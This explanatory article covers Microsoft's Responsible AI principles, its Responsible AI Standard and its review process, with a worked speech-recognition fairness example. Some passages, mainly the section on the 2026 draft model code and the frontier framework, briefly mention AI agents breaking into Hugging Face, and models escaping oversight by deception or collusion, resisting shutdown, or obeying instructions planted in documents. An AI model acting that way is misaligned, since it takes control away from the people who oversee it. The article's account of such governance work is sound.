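# Microsoft's six Responsible AI principles and the Responsible AI Standard

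## What are the six principles, and where did they come from?

Microsoft's six Responsible AI principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The company wants people to follow these values when they build and use artificial intelligence. The principles come from Microsoft's *The Future Computed* (2018), a short book on AI and society released that January, with a foreword by Brad Smith, the company's president, and Harry Shum, then head of its AI and research group. The same six still head the company's web pages on responsible AI. They also underlie the Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook for product teams that the company has recently re-engineered, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026).

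### From Nadella's essay to the book

Eighteen months before the book, on 28 June 2016, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, published an essay called "The Partnership of the Future" in the online magazine Slate. According to ASU News' *In the news* (2016), Nadella argued that human creativity and empathy, combined with AI's computing power, could help against poverty, disease and ignorance. Cosmic Log (2016) counted six "musts" for AI and four for people, and placed the essay in the context of a debate over whether AI could become a "Terminator"-level threat to humanity.

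Nadella started from the novelist Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, under which fictional robots must not harm people, must obey them and must protect themselves, in that order of priority. Digital Trends considered such rules fine for fiction but perhaps too crude for real moral decisions. Nadella's six principles were goals for designers. AI must assist humanity and respect human autonomy, for instance by taking over dangerous work such as mining, an example TechSmart (2016) highlighted. It must be transparent, so that people know something about the machines that hold so much information about them. The other four principles called for efficiency that does not destroy people's dignity, for privacy, for algorithmic accountability so that people can undo unintended harm, and for guards against bias.

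Four of Nadella's goals reappear in the 2018 list: transparency, privacy, accountability, and guarding against bias, which the list calls fairness. The list added two principles, inclusiveness and "reliability and safety". It dropped service to humanity and human dignity as headings, which were the broadest of his goals and probably the hardest to test a product against.

By 2018 Microsoft was addressing worries closer to its products. The chapter on principles in its book *The Future Computed* opens with questions about how to ensure that AI treats everyone fairly, how to make it safe and reliable, how to gain its benefits while protecting privacy, and how to keep control of machines as they become more intelligent. In the blog post that launched the book, Smith and Shum also asked which jobs AI would eliminate and which it would create. Microsoft openly acknowledged its own stake in the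 answers, because people who do not trust AI systems will use them less and withhold the personal data that many of those systems need.

Microsoft presented the principles as a first step towards law, with privacy as its model. In 1973 a US government report set out a handful of Fair Information Practices. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, based its privacy guidelines on them, and the European Union drew on those guidelines for its data protection laws. In the foreword to the book, Smith and Shum called it "unrealistic and even misguided" to think that principles and good practice would be enough without legislation. But they wanted a consensus on principles first, then best practices, and only then regulation. They expected this to take more than a couple of years but less than two decades, a timetable that suited Microsoft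 because it would have to obey the resulting laws.

### What each principle asks

The short wording below comes from *Principles and approach*, Microsoft's current web page on the subject. Most of the detail comes from the book.

Microsoft's fairness principle is that "AI systems should treat all people fairly." A system that advises on medical treatment, loans or jobs, for example, should give the same recommendation to everyone with similar symptoms, finances or qualifications. A hiring tool can breach this principle without anyone intending it. If it is trained on public employment records in which most software developers are men, it may favour men for those jobs, even at an employer that is trying to diversify its staff. Microsoft also warned that people can introduce unfairness when they interpret a system's output. In its example, a loan officer sees a 70 percent risk of default, takes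 it to mean "bad credit risk", and refuses everyone with that score, although nearly a third of them would repay. People do mistake probabilities for certainties, though the example is odd because few lenders want loans with a 70 percent risk of default.

One principle is that "AI systems should perform reliably and safely", and the book extends this to unexpected conditions and deliberate attacks. It describes a research system that helped decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The system learned that patients with asthma died of pneumonia less often than others. This was true, but only because asthma patients, being at greater risk, received faster and more thorough care. Researchers noticed the error, but a hospital that used the system without noticing it might have breached the principle by turning away the patients who most needed a bed.

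The privacy and security principle is that "AI systems should be secure and respect privacy." Microsoft wanted the industry to track when and on what terms a company collected a customer's data, and to audit who uses it. A clinic would fall short on privacy if it gathered patients' records to book appointments and then let a supplier train an advertising model on them without asking. A chatbot would fall short on security if an attacker could trick it into revealing another customer's records.

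Microsoft has slightly reworded its inclusiveness principle since 2018, when it wrote that AI systems should "empower everyone and engage people". The current wording is "engage all people, regardless of their backgrounds". The principle overlaps with fairness, which mostly concerns how a system judges people, but inclusiveness is about whether people can use the system at all. The book's main example is disability. It puts the number of disabled people at more than a billion and describes Seeing AI, a Microsoft phone app that reads signs and describes scenes aloud for people with low vision. A telephone service that accepts only spoken commands and cannot understand a caller with a speech impairment would breach the principle.

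Transparency means that "AI systems should be understandable". A bank breaches this principle when it refuses a loan because of a model's score and cannot tell the applicant the reasons for the score. Publishing the model's code would seldom help. A deep neural network, the kind of model behind most recent AI, learns numerical settings from examples, and a reader will not find a rule like "refuse if income is below X" in them. Microsoft therefore asked designers to describe the key elements of a system as fully and clearly as they can, and to consider whether a simpler model would work.

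The last principle, "People should be accountable for AI systems", means that people can't excuse a decision by saying the computer made it. For example, a welfare office might stop a family's payments on a system's advice, with no official authorized to review the case and the office and its software supplier blaming each other. To prevent such cases, the book recommends internal review boards and periodic checks on whether teams follow agreed practices. For injuries, it recommends ordinary negligence law, under which a maker pays for harm caused by its unreasonable conduct. Microsoft argued that this rule balances innovation against consumer safety. It is also less demanding for makers than strict liability, which can make a company pay however careful it was.

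Microsoft calls transparency and accountability "foundational" to the other four principles because a developer can fail at fairness or safety without knowing it, as the hiring tool and the pneumonia system show. Transparency about how a system works and what data it uses makes such faults easier to spot, and accountability makes someone responsible for correcting them. Aether, Microsoft's internal advisory committee on AI ethics, had part of that responsibility from the start.

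### When two principles conflict

The six principles sometimes conflict, and neither the book nor Microsoft's current page ranks them. Calling transparency and accountability "foundational" does not mean that they take priority in a conflict.

Fairness and privacy can conflict. The simplest way for a lender to check whether its model treats Black and white applicants equally is to compare their approval rates, which requires knowing each applicant's race. A lender that protects privacy by never asking for race cannot measure the gap. Leaving race out of the training data does not close the gap either, because a postcode or surname can stand in for it. Disability is even harder to test for, because many people prefer not to disclose a condition, and there may be so few applicants with any one condition that a test needs sensitive details from most of them. European lawmakers faced the same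 problem. The EU's general data protection law bars companies from processing data on ethnic origin or health except on listed grounds, so the AI Act of 2024 made a narrow exception that lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias.

Microsoft's answer was largely technical. Differential privacy, one of the methods the book recommends, adds a measured amount of random noise to a result so that an observer can learn very little about any one person from it. Another, homomorphic encryption, lets a computer calculate with data that stay encrypted throughout. These methods reduce the conflict but don't remove it. Noise that barely changes an average over a million people can badly distort an average over two hundred, and a fairness test often matters most for small groups. On policy, Microsoft favoured using data. It urged lawmakers to avoid rigid rules because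 sensitivity depends on context. A name in a company directory, for example, needs less protection than the same name in an adoption record.

Transparency can also conflict with security, because a full account of how a fraud detector works helps fraudsters as well as honest customers. It can conflict with reliability too, because replacing a complex model with one that people can understand may make the system less accurate. The principles are not ranked, so whoever builds the system has to choose between them. This is one source of the complaint that such lists are too vague to bind anyone.

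### How the list compares with others

Microsoft's choice of headings was conventional. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, a 2019 paper by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, reviewed 84 sets of guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies. It sorted their contents into eleven broad principles, none of which appeared in all 84 documents. Five appeared in more than half: transparency (in 73), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Microsoft's list covers all five, and its sixth heading, inclusiveness, falls largely within what the paper counted as justice and fairness. But the paper also found that the documents differed widely on what each principle meant and how to carry it out.

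The less common principles in the review included freedom and autonomy, sustainability, dignity and solidarity, none of which is a heading in Microsoft's list. The OECD's AI principles, which governments adopted in May 2019, cover fairness, transparency, safety and accountability, as Microsoft's do. But they begin with inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, and they also include human rights, democratic values and the rule of law. Microsoft's six principles don't mention the environment, democracy or employment, although the book has a chapter on jobs. They also don't identify any use of AI that the company would refuse to build.

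The fear of losing control of intelligent machines, one of the book's opening questions, also has no heading of its own. The book covers it briefly under reliability, where it says developers should work out when a system should hand control to a person. Microsoft's current page addresses it a little more directly, with a question under accountability about how oversight can keep humans "accountable and in control".

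### A code for the models themselves

All six principles address the designers, engineers and managers who build AI systems and the customers who use them. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft AI, the division that develops Microsoft's own AI models, released a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), which describes how the models themselves should behave. The division's chief executive is Mustafa Suleyman. Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the draft is 37 pages long.

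The overriding objective of Microsoft's draft code of conduct is that humans keep meaningful control over AI, according to Woollacott (2026) in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Its opening premise is that "people matter more than AI", which the blogger Reece (2026) welcomed as a rejection of the idea that AI could one day be humanity's peer. Microsoft expects AI systems to surpass human performance in most tasks within the next decade, and the draft calls containing and controlling them "one of the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced", as quoted in MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026).

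*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) gives the fullest summary of the commitments. The draft code sets red lines that neither users nor operators can override. Models must not assist a cyberattack, help with weapons of mass destruction, produce malicious deepfakes, or use deception or collusion to escape human oversight. They must not resist correction, modification or complete shutdown by authorised people. A chain of command puts the code above users' preferences, and a model must ignore any web page or document with instructions to change its rules. Models must keep their reasoning visible and stay within the task that an operator has set. When a model hands work to other AI agents, those agents must have limits at least as strict and must also obey shutdown instructions.

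Some of the draft code's vocabulary is familiar from 2018, but the code shifts duties from the developer to the model. Under the six principles, a developer owes transparency to users and to the people a system affects, while the draft code requires the model not to hide its reasoning. The code also includes outright prohibitions and an order of precedence, which the six principles lack. In that respect it is closer to Asimov's laws than to the list Microsoft drew up after Nadella's essay.

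The six principles cover all of Microsoft's AI work, but the code applies only to the models Microsoft develops in-house, not to the OpenAI models it sells through its Azure cloud service. A rule for a model is also effective only to the extent that training makes the model follow it. Microsoft released the draft shortly after agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Suleyman cited the attack in an interview with Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, and called on AI companies to disclose their models' capabilities to responsible third parties.

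Microsoft had not yet used the code in training when it published the draft. It opened a six-week public consultation, due to end in late October 2026, and promised a revised version towards the end of the year to guide model development from 2027, as Woollacott reported. As of early December 2026, it is unclear what respondents asked for and whether Microsoft has changed the text as a result.

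## What does the Responsible AI Standard require of a product team?

The Responsible AI Standard turns the six principles into tasks for product teams. Microsoft issued the first version internally in 2019 but found it vague, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Ethical AI 2.0*. In June 2022, Microsoft released the second version, v2, to the public after removing internal links, references and examples (Microsoft, 2022). The company has since rebuilt the Standard, but v2 appears to be the latest version whose text is public.

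### How v2 is built

v2 has four levels. Under each principle are goals, which are outcomes that a system must achieve. Under most goals are numbered requirements, the steps that a team must take, and some requirements come with recommended tools. Under fairness, for example, goal F1 is a similar quality of service for different demographic groups. Requirement F1.5 is to test the system against targets that the team has set, and one recommended tool is Fairlearn, a software package for assessing and reducing unfairness in a model. Teams must meet the requirements, but the tools are optional. Microsoft's reference guide to v2 credits a German report of 2020 with influencing this structure, and a core group of more than 30 scientists, lawyers, designers and engineers with writing the text.

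v2 has 17 goals, and 14 of them carry a total of 87 numbered requirements.

| Principle | Goals | Numbered requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | A1 impact assessment; A2 oversight of significant adverse impacts; A3 fit for purpose; A4 data governance and management; A5 human oversight and control | 26 |
| Transparency | T1 intelligibility for decision making; T2 communication to stakeholders; T3 disclosure of AI interaction | 14 |
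| Fairness | F1 quality of service; F2 allocation of resources and opportunities; F3 minimizing stereotyping, demeaning and erasing outputs | 25 |
| Reliability and safety | RS1 reliability and safety guidance; RS2 failures and remediations; RS3 monitoring, feedback and evaluation | 22 |
| Privacy and security | PS1 privacy; PS2 security | 0 |
| Inclusiveness | I1 accessibility | 0 |

All the accountability goals, all the reliability and safety goals, and transparency goal T2 apply to every AI system, making nine in total. The other transparency goals and the fairness goals apply only to certain kinds of system. Fairness goal F2, for instance, covers systems that directly affect who gets a loan, a job, a school place, medical care, housing, insurance or welfare.

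The goals for privacy, security and inclusiveness are one sentence each, and all three defer to other company policies. I1, for example, requires systems to be inclusive "in accordance with the Microsoft Accessibility Standards". Microsoft had decades of experience with internal standards in these areas, so it had little reason to write them again, but an outside reader can't learn from v2 alone what those policies require. V2 also narrows inclusiveness to accessibility, although the principle covers people of all backgrounds. F1 covers some of what I1 leaves out by requiring teams to check whether their data include the groups at risk of worse service.

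### One system, from the first form to the rollback plan

Suppose a team at Microsoft is building a speech-to-text service to sell through Azure, and expects customers to use it to caption meetings and take dictation from doctors. Before development starts, the team fills in an Impact Assessment, using the template that Microsoft (2022) published with v2. The team lists each intended use, the people with a stake in it, and how they might benefit or be harmed. Doctors might save time on typing, while a patient might be harmed if the service transcribes "fifteen milligrams" as "fifty". The team also rates the complexity of the task and picks one of five descriptions of the human role, which range from people who only respond to system alerts to people who must approve the output before anything happens.

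Later parts of the form cover known limitations, predictable failures, misuse, and uses that the team does not support. The team must also answer three yes-or-no questions to identify Sensitive Uses, which are those that could seriously affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury, or threaten human rights. Medical dictation would probably get a yes. The team would then have to report it for central review to the Office of Responsible AI, the department that runs the Standard. Reviewers must approve every assessment before development begins, and the team must update it at least once a year.

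Next the team sets Responsible Release Criteria, the targets it will test the system against before release. For the speech service, these would include an acceptable error rate and the conditions under which it should hold, such as a certain level of background noise. Version 2 of the Standard contains no error limits. One limit could hardly suit both a spelling checker and a medical dictation tool, so each team chooses its own metrics and numbers.

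The team then tests the system, and v2 is sometimes quite specific about how. For example, the team must check on a nearly finished version that people can oversee the system in realistic conditions. If the system informs decisions about people, the team must also check that both the people who use its output and the people affected by the decisions can interpret that output reasonably well. Microsoft added this check partly because research showed that intuitions about what data scientists and ordinary users will understand can be wrong.

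Customers build their own products on this service, so the team must publish a Transparency Note explaining what the service is for, what it can do and where it fails. The note must include evidence of the service's accuracy and explain how far that evidence applies to uses the team did not test. The team reviews the note every year, or sooner if the service changes or new information about its performance emerges.

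The team also has to plan for failures. It should design the system to prevent each predictable failure that is likely to hurt someone, or build a fallback if it can't. For unforeseen failures, it writes a rollback plan that records how long the company would need to roll back the whole system everywhere and to switch off a single feature. v2 sets no maximum for either time. After release, the team monitors the service, gives customers and the public a way to report problems, and repeats many of its earlier tests at intervals it has chosen. If the service stops meeting a target, the team must work out a plan with its reviewers to meet it again.

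Many of these duties require the team to write a document. Anyone who later asks why the service got a spoken dose wrong can look up what the team knew and decided. But complete documentation is weak evidence that a system works well, because the team also set the targets.

### A fairness test on real error rates

Published research on speech recognition shows how much depends on those targets. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers in the United States. They took 2,141 short clips from each group, matched them by the speaker's age and gender and the length of the clip, and compared the machine transcripts with those of human experts. Their measure was the word error rate:

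word error rate = (substituted words + missing words + inserted words) ÷ words actually spoken

Microsoft's system performed best of the five, making 27 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 15 for white speakers. The averages across the five companies were 35 and 19.

Under Requirement F1.4, a team must document any minimum performance for all groups and a maximum difference between groups, either absolute or relative. Microsoft's absolute gap was 0.27 − 0.15 = 0.12, and its relative gap was 0.27 ÷ 0.15 = 1.8. The limits below are invented, but a team could choose any of them under v2.

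| Limit the team might choose | Microsoft's measured figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of at most 0.30 for every group | 0.27 for the worse-served group | Pass |
| Error rate of at most 0.25 for every group | 0.27 for the worse-served group | Fail |
| Absolute gap of at most 0.15 | 0.12 | Pass |
| Absolute gap of at most 0.10 | 0.12 | Fail |
| One group's error rate at most 2 times the other's | 1.8 times | Pass |
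| One group's error rate at most 1.5 times the other's | 1.8 times | Fail |

Whether a service passes depends on how the gap is measured as well as on the size of the limit. If Microsoft halved both error rates, to 0.135 and 0.075, the absolute gap would fall to 0.06 but the ratio would stay at 1.8. A team with a limit on the absolute gap could therefore pass by improving the service for everyone, while Black speakers still got nearly twice as many errors as white speakers. A team could also report accuracy instead of errors. At the original error rates, the same transcripts would score 73 percent for Black speakers and 85 percent for white speakers, a score only 14 percent lower for Black speakers.

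An average can also hide the worst results. Across the five systems, 23 percent of clips from Black speakers had more than one error for every two words, a level at which a transcript may be useless, compared with 1.6 percent of clips from white speakers. F1.1 partly addresses this problem by requiring teams to consider groups defined by a combination of factors. Koenecke and colleagues found an average error rate of 0.41 for Black men and 0.30 for Black women, a difference that a test by race alone would miss.

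The results also depend on which speakers a team tests. Among Black speakers, the median error rate was 0.38 in Princeville, North Carolina, but 0.20 in Rochester, New York, close to the rates for white speakers in California. The Rochester speakers used fewer features of African American Vernacular English, so a team that recruited its testers there might have found almost no gap between Black and white speakers.

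Microsoft's pre-release testing missed the problem, and when it announced v2, the company admitted that the tests had not accounted well enough for how people from different backgrounds and regions speak. It brought in a sociolinguist, set out to collect more varied speech, and modeled v2's fairness goals on this approach.

### What happens when a team misses its target

Suppose the speech team had set a maximum gap of 0.10 and measured 0.12. F1.6 requires the team to reconsider the design, including training data and algorithm, and to try to narrow the gap. It must consult a lawyer about how to handle any trade-offs with the system's performance. Under F1.7 the team records any "justifiable factors" that account for the remaining gap, such as background noise. Under F1.8 it documents the results. F1.9 requires it to tell customers which groups may get worse service, how large the remaining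 gaps are, and what justifiable factors explain them.

None of these four requirements bars release. A team that reconsidered its design, failed to close the gap and disclosed it would have complied with F1. v2 also does not define "justifiable". The speech team might blame the recording conditions, because the Black and white speakers in the 2020 study came from two separate collections of recordings. The systems themselves were probably mostly at fault, since errors rose with the use of African American Vernacular English, but F1 provides no test for whether the team's explanation would count as a justification.

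Automatically stopping a launch over a missed target would also have drawbacks. Teams would have a reason to set looser targets, and an imperfect captioning service may still help the people it serves less well. Disclosure in a Transparency Note at least lets a buyer decide whether to use the service, but the buyer may be a hospital or an employer, and the people whose words are captioned incorrectly may never see the note.

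Some other goals are stricter. A team that misses its targets for human oversight must work out with its reviewers how to manage the gap until it can close it. If a system cannot meet its reliability targets, the team must reconsider the intended uses. For a Sensitive Use with extra quality requirements, the Office of Responsible AI decides how to proceed. v2 also calls for the Impact Assessment to be reviewed again before each new release stage. A reviewer might well object to a large fairness gap at that point, but v2 does not list any results that would oblige them to.

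### Azure Face and "fit for purpose"

Goal A3, "fit for purpose", can require a team to give up a use. If the evidence does not support an intended use, the team must either stop promoting that use and warn customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system. When Microsoft published v2 of the Standard, it announced that it would retire the features of Azure Face, its face analysis service, that inferred emotions from facial expressions. It also retired estimates of gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup.

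Microsoft explained the decision on emotions in most detail. Experts inside and outside the company had pointed out that scientists do not agree on a definition of emotions, and that inferences about them may not carry over from one use, region or group to another. They also raised privacy concerns. A3.2 requires a team to document how well a model's output represents the concept it stands for, a requirement that emotion inference has difficulty meeting. A model might detect smiles accurately, and equally accurately for every group, but still be a poor guide to whether people are happy, so it could pass a fairness test under F1 and fail A3.

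The withdrawal is good evidence that work under the Standard changed a product customers were already using, although the explanation for it comes from Microsoft itself. The withdrawal was also gradual and partial. *Ethical AI 2.0* reported that existing customers could keep using the features until June 2023. Microsoft ruled out "open-ended API access", a general connection that would let customers' own software use the feature. It promised careful analysis of other systems that claim to infer emotions, but did not promise to ban them.

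### Rules for generative AI and the most capable models

v2 works best for a system with a few known uses and with answers that testers can mark right or wrong. Chatbots have many uses and often no single right answer. The Impact Assessment template gives a system that writes prose as an example of a complex task, for which "there may be no clearly incorrect answer". Goal F3, on outputs that stereotype, demean or erase groups of people, clearly applies to such systems, but it is the only fairness goal that does not require Responsible Release Criteria. v2 acknowledges that methods for reducing these harms were less advanced than those for F1 and F2.

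Microsoft added generative AI requirements based on the Standard in 2023. According to Microsoft's 2026 transparency report, the company added guidance in 2024 and 2025 on newer features, such as AI that remembers its users, operates a computer or acts more autonomously.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covers models so capable that they could threaten national security or public safety on a large scale. It grew out of voluntary commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other AI developers made in May 2024. The February 2025 version tracked three capabilities: helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping them carry out destructive cyberattacks, and doing expert-level work autonomously. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), an update a year later, added harmful manipulation of people's behavior or beliefs, and loss of control,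 in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Microsoft first runs its most advanced models through benchmarks of general abilities such as reasoning and software engineering. If a model shows frontier capabilities, Microsoft assesses it more deeply, trying to draw out the most it can do, and rates each tracked capability low, medium, high or critical. For weapons, a model rates medium if it gives an expert some help with a known threat. It rates high if it gives meaningful help with a known threat to someone with only a general technical education. Models rated high or critical need safeguards that bring the risk down to medium or low before release. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate.

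This promise is stronger than anything in F1. But Microsoft's executives make the final decision on deployment, and the thresholds are verbal descriptions that leave room for judgement. As of the February 2026 update, Microsoft was still researching how to assess loss of control and manipulation and had set no thresholds for either, so it is unclear what would trigger a pause over either risk.

The update also changed which models Microsoft tests and when. The 2025 version covered any model whose initial training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and any that Microsoft expected to have frontier capabilities. The 2026 version mostly follows the scope of laws in the European Union, California and New York. Microsoft still repeats the benchmarks at least every six months, but it now repeats the deeper assessment when a model's risk changes materially instead of on that schedule.

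### The 2026 Standard

An AI application today may combine models from Microsoft and other companies with outside tools and data. Version 2 of the Standard mostly treats a system as something one Microsoft team designs and controls. *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), Microsoft's announcement of the rebuilt Standard, describes new rules that depend on which component a team is working on and whether Microsoft develops or only deploys it.

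The Developer Chapter covers AI that Microsoft builds. The Deployer Chapter, which is new to the Standard, covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft gives to its employees or offers through its own websites and products. A team deploying one of these applications has to assess it, evaluate the risks of the planned use, prepare for incidents and inform users. The team cannot proceed with a use in one of Microsoft's restricted categories. For other uses, it records the remaining risk and its reasons for proceeding, much as v2 requires teams to document and disclose a missed fairness target.

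The Developer Chapter divides AI into three layers: models, platform services and applications. The speech-to-text service would be a platform service, and a meeting app that used it for captions an application. Each layer has core requirements that always apply, starting with a duty to "know" the technology by working out whether its capabilities or uses call for extra checks. Scenario requirements apply only in particular cases, such as frontier models or AI agents that carry out tasks for a user. Microsoft can therefore change the rules for agents without rewriting the rest. During the rebuild, Microsoft analyzed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws so that teams could meet legal duties more efficiently.

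One set of scenario requirements is the Sensitive Interactions Policy, which covers open-ended conversations with AI that remembers people and adapts to them across sessions. Teams must use techniques to stop the AI from behaving as if it were human and must set boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger safeguards for young people. The closest goal in v2 was T3, which requires certain systems to tell people that they are dealing with AI, but this does little for users who become attached despite knowing that.

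Teams still have to choose their own limits. When Microsoft built MAI-Image-1, an image generator launched in autumn 2025, the team tested the raw model, added filters for prompts and images, and tested again. It found that the model sometimes drew children when a prompt only implied them, as in "people jumping on a trampoline". The team made the filter more sensitive, accepting that it would block some harmless images. This was probably sensible, but Microsoft's account gives no error rates, so outsiders cannot examine the trade-off as they can with the speech figures.

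Microsoft does not appear to have published the full text of the 2026 Standard. Its announcement refers readers to the transparency report, which describes the Standard's structure and gives examples. Some related policies are public, including the Frontier Governance Framework. In its entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Microsoft said it had released more detail on its policies for particular scenarios "in some cases". Without the full text, outsiders cannot count the new requirements, or check whether a speech team must still set a maximum gap between groups and what it must do if it exceeds that maximum.

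## Who reviews Microsoft's AI systems, and what can they stop?

The Responsible AI Standard lets product teams set most of their own targets, so much depends on who checks their choices. The Office of Responsible AI reviews the riskiest systems. It can add requirements, limit who may use a product, or advise the company to turn a customer down. Senior executives decide the hardest cases. Everyone with a formal say in these decisions works for Microsoft or sits on its board.

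### Aether, the first reviewers

Reviews began with the advisory committee Aether, whose name stands for "AI and ethics in engineering and research". Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher, founded it with Brad Smith, the company's president. *Aether Committee*, a page on Horvitz's website, dates the founding to 2016, while Microsoft dates the launch to 2017. The page also calls 2017 the committee's first year, so the two men may have set it up in 2016 and started work a few months later.

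By April 2019 Aether included more than 100 employees, according to Axios' *Microsoft out-savvies Google on AI ethics*. They came from engineering, research, sales and other departments. Six working groups covered bias and fairness, engineering practices, interaction between people and AI, explanations of AI recommendations, safety and robustness, and sensitive uses. In 2017 the sensitive uses group proposed the criteria Microsoft still uses to decide which systems need special review, and Aether built a review process around them.

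Aether could recommend that Microsoft stop a project but could not order it to. IT Pro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* describes Aether as a non-binding body without the power to create or enforce policy. When a case was new or difficult, the working group took it to the full committee. If questions remained, the committee put them to Microsoft's senior leaders, often with several options and the trade-offs of each.

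The committee still advises on new technology through what it calls Laser studies, in which experts from across the company spend weeks or months examining a system that could be disruptive. They studied early versions of GitHub Copilot, which writes computer code, and GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and gave the product teams guidance months before general release. On his website, Horvitz calls these studies influential but gives no examples of what the teams changed. Another Aether project, begun in 2019 to find ways to certify where a photo or video came from, led Microsoft and several news organizations to develop what became the Content Credentials standard.

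### The Office of Responsible AI

In 2019 Microsoft moved the reviews to a new department, the Office of Responsible AI, which unlike Aether can set rules for the whole company. Natasha Crampton, formerly Aether's chief counsel, has led it since July 2019. The Office wrote the Standard with help from Aether's experts. Crampton described the Office to IT Pro as the "governance complement" to Aether's advisory work.

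Microsoft's *Putting principles into practice*, an undated paper from the Standard's pilot phase, lists four jobs for the Office: setting internal rules, preparing staff and customers to follow them, reviewing sensitive cases, and helping shape public policy. The last job creates some tension with the others, because the Office reviews Microsoft's products and also helps the company influence the laws that will govern them.

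### How a Sensitive Use review works

A team must report a system to the Office if its foreseeable use or misuse would meet any of the three triggers in the Impact Assessment. Software that prioritizes access to healthcare, for example, can affect a person's life opportunities. A faulty safety alert system in a factory can cause injury, and computer vision cameras in public spaces can threaten human rights if they deter people from assembling.

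Because the wording includes "misuse," a team can't avoid review simply by listing harmless intended uses. The trigger on legal status and life opportunities also seems broader than in the pilot-phase paper, where it covered AI that might directly result in someone being denied a service such as a loan or a school place. The current wording would more clearly cover a tool that only influences a human official's decision.

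Any employee can start a review, including a salesperson whose customer has asked for something worrying. In the process the pilot-phase paper describes, the employee submits the case through a central tool, which sends it to a Responsible AI Champion, a colleague who advises that part of the company on the rules. The champion and the Office gather the facts with the project team and assess how the system might affect individuals and society.

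They then check whether Microsoft has already decided a similar case. If it has, they can reuse the guidance from that case. If it has not, or if the case needs more expertise, a panel of specialists discusses it. This panel was originally Aether's working group on sensitive uses. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the Office now has a Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies team, whose members have backgrounds ranging from cybersecurity to international relations. On complex cases, a Sensitive Uses Panel adds experts in subjects such as human rights and privacy.

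Following precedent saves time and should help reviewers treat similar customers alike, as it does in court. But courts usually publish their reasons, while Microsoft has described only a few of its cases, so outsiders cannot check whether it follows its own precedents.

The most sensitive and novel cases go to the Senior Leadership Team, the company's top executives, for a final decision. Most cases are presumably decided at a lower level. Reviewers can let a project proceed, often with requirements beyond those in the Standard. These might include technical safeguards, training for the customer's staff or a narrower purpose. Reviewers can also restrict access to approved customers or advise the project team not to proceed.

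When Microsoft refuses a use of AI, the refusal can become a general rule. The Office defines and periodically updates a list of restricted uses, and some reviews have led to new "red lines" (Microsoft, 2021). Microsoft also created internal restrictions to match the European Union's AI Act, which banned practices such as social scoring, the rating of people on their behavior or personal traits.

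### What the case numbers show

The Sensitive Uses team has processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, according to Microsoft's 2026 transparency report. More than 450 of them arrived between July 2025 and June 2026, or about 38 a month. In the first year and a half, the company counted a little over 200 reviews, or about 11 a month.

Over 30 percent of the latest cases involved AI agents, tools that operate a computer, or other autonomous features in office software. Nearly 30 percent were systems built for particular customers. About a fifth of those were for healthcare and life sciences, and a tenth were for financial services.

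Microsoft also reports nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features over the same twelve months, done through a separate and more routine process. An employee answers a few factual questions about a planned release, and an internal tool selects the requirements that fit the release's level of risk. Some products may go through both processes, so adding the two totals could count them twice.

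The sections on these reviews in the 2025 and 2026 reports do not give the number of cases that Microsoft refused, restricted or changed, so the totals mainly measure workload. The growth in cases could mean that employees have become better at reporting risky projects, or only that Microsoft is building more AI. The totals also leave out unreported systems that met a trigger.

A low refusal rate could mean that reviewers are lenient, or that teams abandon bad ideas before submitting them. A count of projects that reviewers substantially changed would help distinguish between these explanations. Confidentiality is a stronger reason to withhold customers' names than to withhold totals. Microsoft already publishes a breakdown of reports to its security response center, including the 28 percent of cases in 2025 that it classed as "not a vulnerability". It could presumably publish a similar breakdown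 for Sensitive Uses.

### Cases that Microsoft has disclosed

In a lecture at Carnegie Mellon University in April 2018, Horvitz made the best-known claim that reviewers had stopped something. "Significant sales have been cut off," he said, adding that "this committee has teeth". He said the terms of other sales included limits, such as a ban on using Microsoft's pattern recognition to recognize faces. GeekWire asked for details, but the company's statement named no customers or applications.

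Microsoft then told Business Insider that it had not cut off any existing customers, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft gives up "significant sales" over AI ethics concerns*, which concluded that Horvitz must have meant potential ones. CIO Dive also updated its article to say "potential customers". Turning away new business can still cost a company money, but it is easier than ending an existing contract. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell how large the lost sales were.

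In a second case, a local police department in California wanted to run real-time facial recognition on officers' body cameras and patrol cars' dashboard cameras. Smith later said publicly that Microsoft had turned down the deal. According to Microsoft, the review found this use premature, partly because the technology would have to work in uncontrolled conditions. Microsoft says the company also concluded from the review that facial recognition needed a public debate and new laws. It dates its red line on this use to 2018.

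Microsoft's training page *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes a similar request, possibly from the same customer. An unnamed law enforcement agency wanted to use facial recognition to check drivers' identities at traffic stops, speed up check-in at prisons, and verify prisoners' identities as they moved around inside. Aether's working group decided on each use separately. It refused to support the use at traffic stops because a false match could lead to a wrongful arrest, and research had found more errors for women and minorities. After Microsoft explained this, the agency dropped the idea.

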